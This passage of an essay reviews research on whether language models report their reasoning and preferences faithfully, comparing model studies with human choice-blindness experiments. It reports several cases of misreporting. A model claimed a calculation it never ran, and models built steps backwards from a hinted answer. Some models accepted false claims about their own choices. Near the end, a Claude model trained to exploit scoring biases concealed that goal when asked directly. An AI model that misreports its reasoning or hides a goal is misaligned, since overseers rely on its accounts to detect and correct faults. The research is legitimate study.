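There are two reasons for caution. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of its results may be artefacts of the tools. The model may also have treated the question as a request to show how to add 36 and 59, much as Swati took the interviewer's question as a request to defend her choice. It would be more direct to ask whether the model carried a digit or combined an estimate with a last digit.

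Another of Anthropic's examples is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, the model claimed to have run a calculation, but the team found no evidence of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead there. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its internal activity did include the step it wrote down. The written steps can look convincing whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer, so a reader can't rely on them to identify the faithful explanation.

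### Swapped preferences in people and models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the method of the 2005 face study on both people and models. Wu was interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of AI-written answers. This training assumes that the choices reflect stable preferences.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. They had to justify ten of their choices on a page that showed only one answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." In four of the ten cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

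| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Content from the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Content from the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page then showed the rejected answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

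Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly resemble praise for a rejected woman's earrings. The 69 in the second row suggest that many people remembered what they had liked and didn't compare it with the page, as in the pension experiment. The 9% probably understates how many people noticed, because Wu counted only explicit objections, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, though the questions may have helped them work it out. Language models first coded the justifications, and Wu reports a manual check of the categories in the table.

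Some participants may have had little preference to defend. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices.

Wu then tested 15 models from eight providers, all from the generation released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Several are small or inexpensive versions, and the results may not apply to the stronger models of 2026. Each model read 200 pairs of answers, chose the better answer in each pair and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

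Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, so they detected nearly all the swaps. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials, so they detected at most about 67% to 96% of the swaps. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 detected 99 of 100 swaps. In a case it missed, it first called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same answer as clear and relevant.

The models could read their earlier choices and reasons in the conversation, while the human participants had only their memories, so the results don't show that models know their own preferences better than people do. To make the task harder, Wu had the models give only a letter at first, with no reasons. Acceptance of swapped choices then rose significantly in four of the 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%",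 but six models still detected almost every swap, and one accepted fewer than before. The letter was still in the conversation, so the experiment tests whether a model corrects a false statement about a record it can read, which it could do without introspection.

In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. A coding error spoiled this condition for two models. The other 13 gave in on a median of 91.4% of trials. This suggests that their original preferences were not very firm, though giving in is not necessarily misreporting, since a model may prefer the other answer from then on. Wu also says that models accepted the false statement more often when their preference was weak, but Wu called a preference weak when it disagreed with the human label, and a model could disagree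 with people very consistently.

Finally, Wu reversed some of the human choices used to train two small models that score answers. Reversing about 16% of the choices for one model, and 33% for the other, halved the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reversing 10% lowered the first model's accuracy on the usual measure by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers could easily miss the damage. But this doesn't show that choice blindness causes such damage, because in Wu's human experiment the swap came after the participant's original choice had been recorded.

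### Models that describe their preferences correctly

Cue tests show what a model reports without being asked. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues instead asked models directly what drove their choices, as Morris and colleagues had asked the renters in their study. Adam Morris worked on both studies.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They assigned each of 100 characters one kind of purchase, such as a flat for Macbeth. For each character, they drew random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without stating the weights.

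The models learned to choose between new options much as the intended weights implied, and the weights estimated from their choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the correlations for the original models were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the accuracy. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because those choices were not in the conversation.

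Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because ordinary preferences are easier to guess from common sense than random ones, and the researchers didn't test whether another model could have guessed the ordinary ones.

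Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with the renters, for whom they cite a correlation of about 0.80. The two figures measure different things, because the models' correlation pools the attributes of all the characters, while the renters' figure averages a separate correlation for each person. The researchers also leave open whether the models introspected, since training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may, as a side effect, have trained it to say that Macbeth wants them.

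In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model acting as an observer. They count a model as introspecting if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data and question, does not report. They trained both models on the same examples of the first model's behavior, then had both predict how it would respond to new prompts, without writing out any reasoning. For example, the models predicted the second letter of its answer, or whether it would choose the option that made more money.

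| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability can't explain the gap. Extra examples didn't close it, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

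*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models needed special training to succeed, and that the comparison didn't control for how similar the two models were. A model is identical to itself, so for a fair comparison, the model observing it should be as similar to it as possible. The paper controls for similarity in its own tests of knowledge of language, and concludes that the models fail to introspect.

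Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its answer, such as the second letter, by silently computing the answer and then picking out that property. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story. It would also mean that the models can predict what they would say without being able to explain why they would say it.

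The advantage disappeared on the question closest to confabulation: whether the model would change its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. A model can therefore be better than an observer at predicting its next word but no better at predicting whether a user's doubt will change its answer. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction between people's plans and the influences on their judgements.

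### Which internal states a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) suggests how a model could use information without being able to report it. The paper identifies patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that, averaged over many contexts, make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Only about 25 of these patterns were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

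This small part largely determined what the model said it had in mind. When asked to think of a sport, the model was going to say soccer, but it said rugby after the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part made up of word patterns and the remainder. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, which contained about 93% of the variation.

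The model also used these word patterns in its reasoning. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps changed the answer accordingly 70% of the time. So if the model reported that it had been thinking of a spider, its report could draw on a state that had helped produce the answer.

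But the model used some information without relying on its word patterns. In one test, researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and had the model read a Spanish passage. It said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke its lines at about the right width although no numbers appeared among its word patterns. A number appeared only when someone asked how long a line was, and altering it changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines.

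The model that wrote Spanish and reported French partly resembles P.S., who also spoke without the information that had guided his hand. However, the line width became available for report as soon as someone asked for it, whereas asking P.S. about the shovel didn't give his left hemisphere access to the snow scene. The Spanish error occurred only because the researchers had interfered, so it doesn't show how often models make such errors on their own.

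The researchers picked out the patterns by their effect on words, which guaranteed some connection with reports. Their comparison with the remaining 93% helps correct this bias, but the method still misses concepts that take several words to name. The experiments also test whether a model can name a concept or a fact about a text. Saying "spider" is much easier than saying that a professor's remark tipped the answer to C.

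### What counts as the true cause

A researcher can tell whether a cue changed a model's answer by asking the question with and without it. Ericsson and Simon's objection about the shoppers applies here too, because a model given the professor's remark does not have its answer to the version without it. It may be able to report that it considered the remark, but not that it would otherwise have chosen B.

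Leaving out the remark also doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. The remark might have led the model to look for reasons to choose C, and those reasons might then have led to its answer, as in Sylvia's case. Or the model might have picked C at once and written the reasoning to fit, as in Roberto's.

Young describes a method that could help distinguish these two possibilities in models. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answers changed. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the written reasoning had some influence on it. They found that this influence varied substantially between tasks. The method works only for reasoning that comes before the answer, because an explanation given afterwards, as in the addition example, cannot have influenced the answer.

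### Theories learned from text

The addition example is the best evidence that models sometimes explain themselves with something like Nisbett and Wilson's causal theories. A model's training text contains many such theories, mostly about people. A woman who says she carried the 1 is probably right, because she learned to describe the method as she learned to use it. The model learned the description from text but developed its own way of adding, so a theory that is usually true of people could be wrong about the model every time.

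Such theories can't explain all of the models' reports. The retrained models described Macbeth's taste in ceilings with some accuracy, even though it had been chosen at random and the training text gave no clue to it. To find out which explanations rest on general theories, researchers could show a second model the first one's questions and answers and ask it to explain the answers. If the second model also said that the first had carried the 1, the first model's explanation wouldn't be evidence that it had private information. If the first model described its reasons more accurately than the second could, the first would have some advantage, although a second model with a very similar network might share it.

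### Whether a model has attitudes to misreport

A model can make Kate's mistake only if it has an attitude to be mistaken about. If a preference is a stable pattern in what someone chooses and says, the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained may have preferences, since their choices followed much the same weights across thousands of new options. But they were choosing on behalf of Macbeth and 99 other characters, so they might have been describing a character rather than themselves. The models that gave up their choice as soon as Wu's experimenter disagreed are less likely to have preferences. When one of them said that it preferred Response A, it may have had no lasting preference to misreport.

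Philosophers who think that attitudes also require feelings, or a particular kind of mental representation, could deny that either group of models had preferences. This wouldn't affect the cue tests, because an explanation can be unfaithful whether or not the model believes it.

Confabulation also requires sincerity. The Lund participants' surprise when they learned about the swaps was some evidence that they had been sincere. A model's expression of surprise would be weaker evidence, because the model has learned from text how people respond to such news.

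A model's internal activity may be more informative than its own account. Anthropic reports that a version of Claude trained to exploit the biases of a scoring system tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, although researchers could find signs of it inside the model. The 2026 research likewise found the words "reward" and "bias" among the internal patterns of a model with similar training. A model that leaves out a goal active in this way may be concealing it, if a model can conceal anything, whereas the man who praised the earrings had nothing comparable to conceal.
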